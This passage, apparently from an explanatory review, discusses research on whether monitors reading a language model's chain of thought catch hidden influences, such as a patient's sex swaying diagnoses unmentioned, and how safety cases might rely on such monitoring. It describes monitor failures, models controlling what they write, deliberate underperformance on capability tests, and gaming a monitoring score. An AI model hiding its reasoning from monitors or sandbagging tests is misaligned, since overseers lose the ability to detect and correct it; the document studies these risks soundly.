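where *p*₁ is the rate of correct answers with the fact and *p*₀ the rate without it. The true share can be higher, because the model may also have used the fact in cases that it could have solved without it.

Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read the correct chains and judged whether each one used the fact in its reasoning. Repeating the patient's record at the start didn't count. Its judgments matched the researchers' on 93% to 95% of 498 labels. If the share of correct chains that openly use the fact is at least the required share, *R*, the monitoring score is 1. Otherwise, the score is that share divided by *R*. In the example with *R* = 20%, if 2% of the correct chains openly use the patient's sex, the score is 0.1.

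Among correct answers that needed the steps, the patient's sex had an influence in at least 19%, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" in at least 24%. The chains almost never mentioned either influence, and both scores were close to zero. On a second medical dataset, with 48 possible illnesses, the model often left out the influence of the patient's sex and age. The researchers also found failures in three other open models, the largest with 31 billion parameters.

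Rationalization in the usual sense doesn't explain these results, since the model would almost never have given the correct answer at once. But the 1% test shows only that this model needs steps with this prompt, which is a weaker kind of necessity than the theorems establish. No asymptotic theorem applies, because the record has a fixed number of facts and there are ten possible diagnoses. More training or filler tokens might also raise the model's accuracy without steps. This distinction matters little to a developer who has to monitor the current model.

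### Influence that runs through the steps

One possible explanation is that the model adds the influence of the patient's sex at the end, like the postcode rule. Bürger and colleagues tested this on chains that the model had written without seeing the patient's sex. In each chain, they found the earliest point after which the model's preferred diagnosis no longer changed. They froze the text up to that point, along with the vectors the model had stored for it, then added the patient's sex to the record and made the model answer.

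If the fact could take effect in the last step, this should have reproduced most of its influence. It reproduced only about 7% of the effect of the patient's sex and 14% of the effect of the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore went through the written reasoning, which puts these failures at Level 2 or higher. This is worse for the monitoring argument than the postcode example, because here the influence passed through the necessary chain and readers still couldn't see it.

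Small shifts at many points could produce this result. Suppose a chain makes five borderline judgments, such as whether a hormone level counts as high, and the diagnosis follows the majority. If each judgment is a coin flip, the majority favors a given diagnosis half the time. If the patient's sex raises the chance that each judgment favors that diagnosis to 60%, the majority favors it 68% of the time. Each judgment would look reasonable to a reader, and the chain would not need to mention sex in any of them.

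Bürger and colleagues also suggest that the model may apply different normal ranges for men and women, or reason about the patient's sex, without writing this in the chain. They don't know which explanation is right. Using different ranges would be good medicine, and a doctor might not write it down either. But someone checking the model for bias would learn nothing from the chain in any of these cases.

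These results are limited evidence about dangerous behaviour because the tasks were harmless and the models fairly small. The experiments examined why a model gave an answer, which is often harder to see than what it is doing. A monitor that misses the effect of a patient's sex might still detect a plan to steal data, especially one with many steps. The researchers also acknowledge that a model could get a perfect score by claiming that every fact influenced it.

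### When monitoring might become reliable

Bürger and colleagues hypothesize that monitoring becomes reliable at Level 3.*m* when *m* is large enough, meaning that the model has to spend many consecutive passes mainly on the monitored property. They exclude cases where training has put direct pressure on the chain, the model is good at controlling what it writes, or its reasoning is illegible. The hypothesis would reconcile their results with the 2025 finding by Emmons and colleagues, whose tasks they think very likely reached Level 3.*m*, though nobody measured that.

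They did not test the hypothesis or suggest a value for *m*. The hypothesis doesn't follow from the definition of the level either, because a model could devote a hundred passes to a plan while writing unrelated words, as models do when they use filler tokens. So the hypothesis, like premise 4, depends on models habitually using words in their ordinary sense. Some of the exceptions may also become common. GPT-6 Astra already has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, although, as Davies and Bearman point out, a model with this ability doesn't necessarily use it to mislead.

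The required number of passes also depends on the model. If a newer model can plan a particular kind of cheat in one pass, that cheat moves from Level 3.*m* to a lower level, even if the task and the monitor haven't changed. A developer would have to remeasure the level for each model and each kind of harm.

Researchers could test the hypothesis by making a harmless stand-in for the harmful choice depend on the product of a long list of shuffles. The model would then need many passes to compute the property itself, and the researchers could vary the length of the list to see when a monitor starts to detect the choice. If the usual conjecture is true, the theorems imply that this task has no shallow shortcut, but whether the monitor succeeds would still have to be tested.

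### What a safety case can cite

A safety case is an argument that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) proposes a two-part safety case. The developer first shows that the model can't do dangerous things without its chain of thought, and then that a monitor would detect any reasoning in the chain that enables them.

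Schulz bases the first part on capability tests, which can overestimate or underestimate what a model can do without written steps. A model that isn't allowed to reason before answering may still work through the problem in the answer itself. It may also do worse than it could because the testers didn't give it filler tokens that would have helped or because it deliberately underperformed.

An expressivity theorem avoids the problem of underestimation because it applies to every setting of the weights. If a dangerous task contained a problem with a known low limit on performance, at a length where the bound applied to the model, then no prompt, filler or further training would let the model do the task reliably without the content of its reasoning chain. A safety case could properly cite the theorem for this claim. So far, nobody has shown that any dangerous task meets these conditions.

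A safety case could also cite the theorems to support a more modest claim about architecture. A developer could promise that the next model won't exceed a certain depth between written tokens, and outsiders who knew the design could check this. The safety case would still depend on treating the tokens as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as a judgment call.

The second part of Schulz's safety case has to rest on experiments, since no theorem shows that a monitor will understand the chain or find the relevant reasoning in it. The chain doesn't have to be a complete account of the model's thinking, as long as the model can't do the dangerous reasoning without the monitor noticing. Schulz adds that any route to catastrophe without monitorable reasoning needs a separate safety case. The results of Bürger and colleagues suggest that this separate case should cover harms from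 a hidden influence on many ordinary decisions, such as a consistent bias in medical or lending advice.
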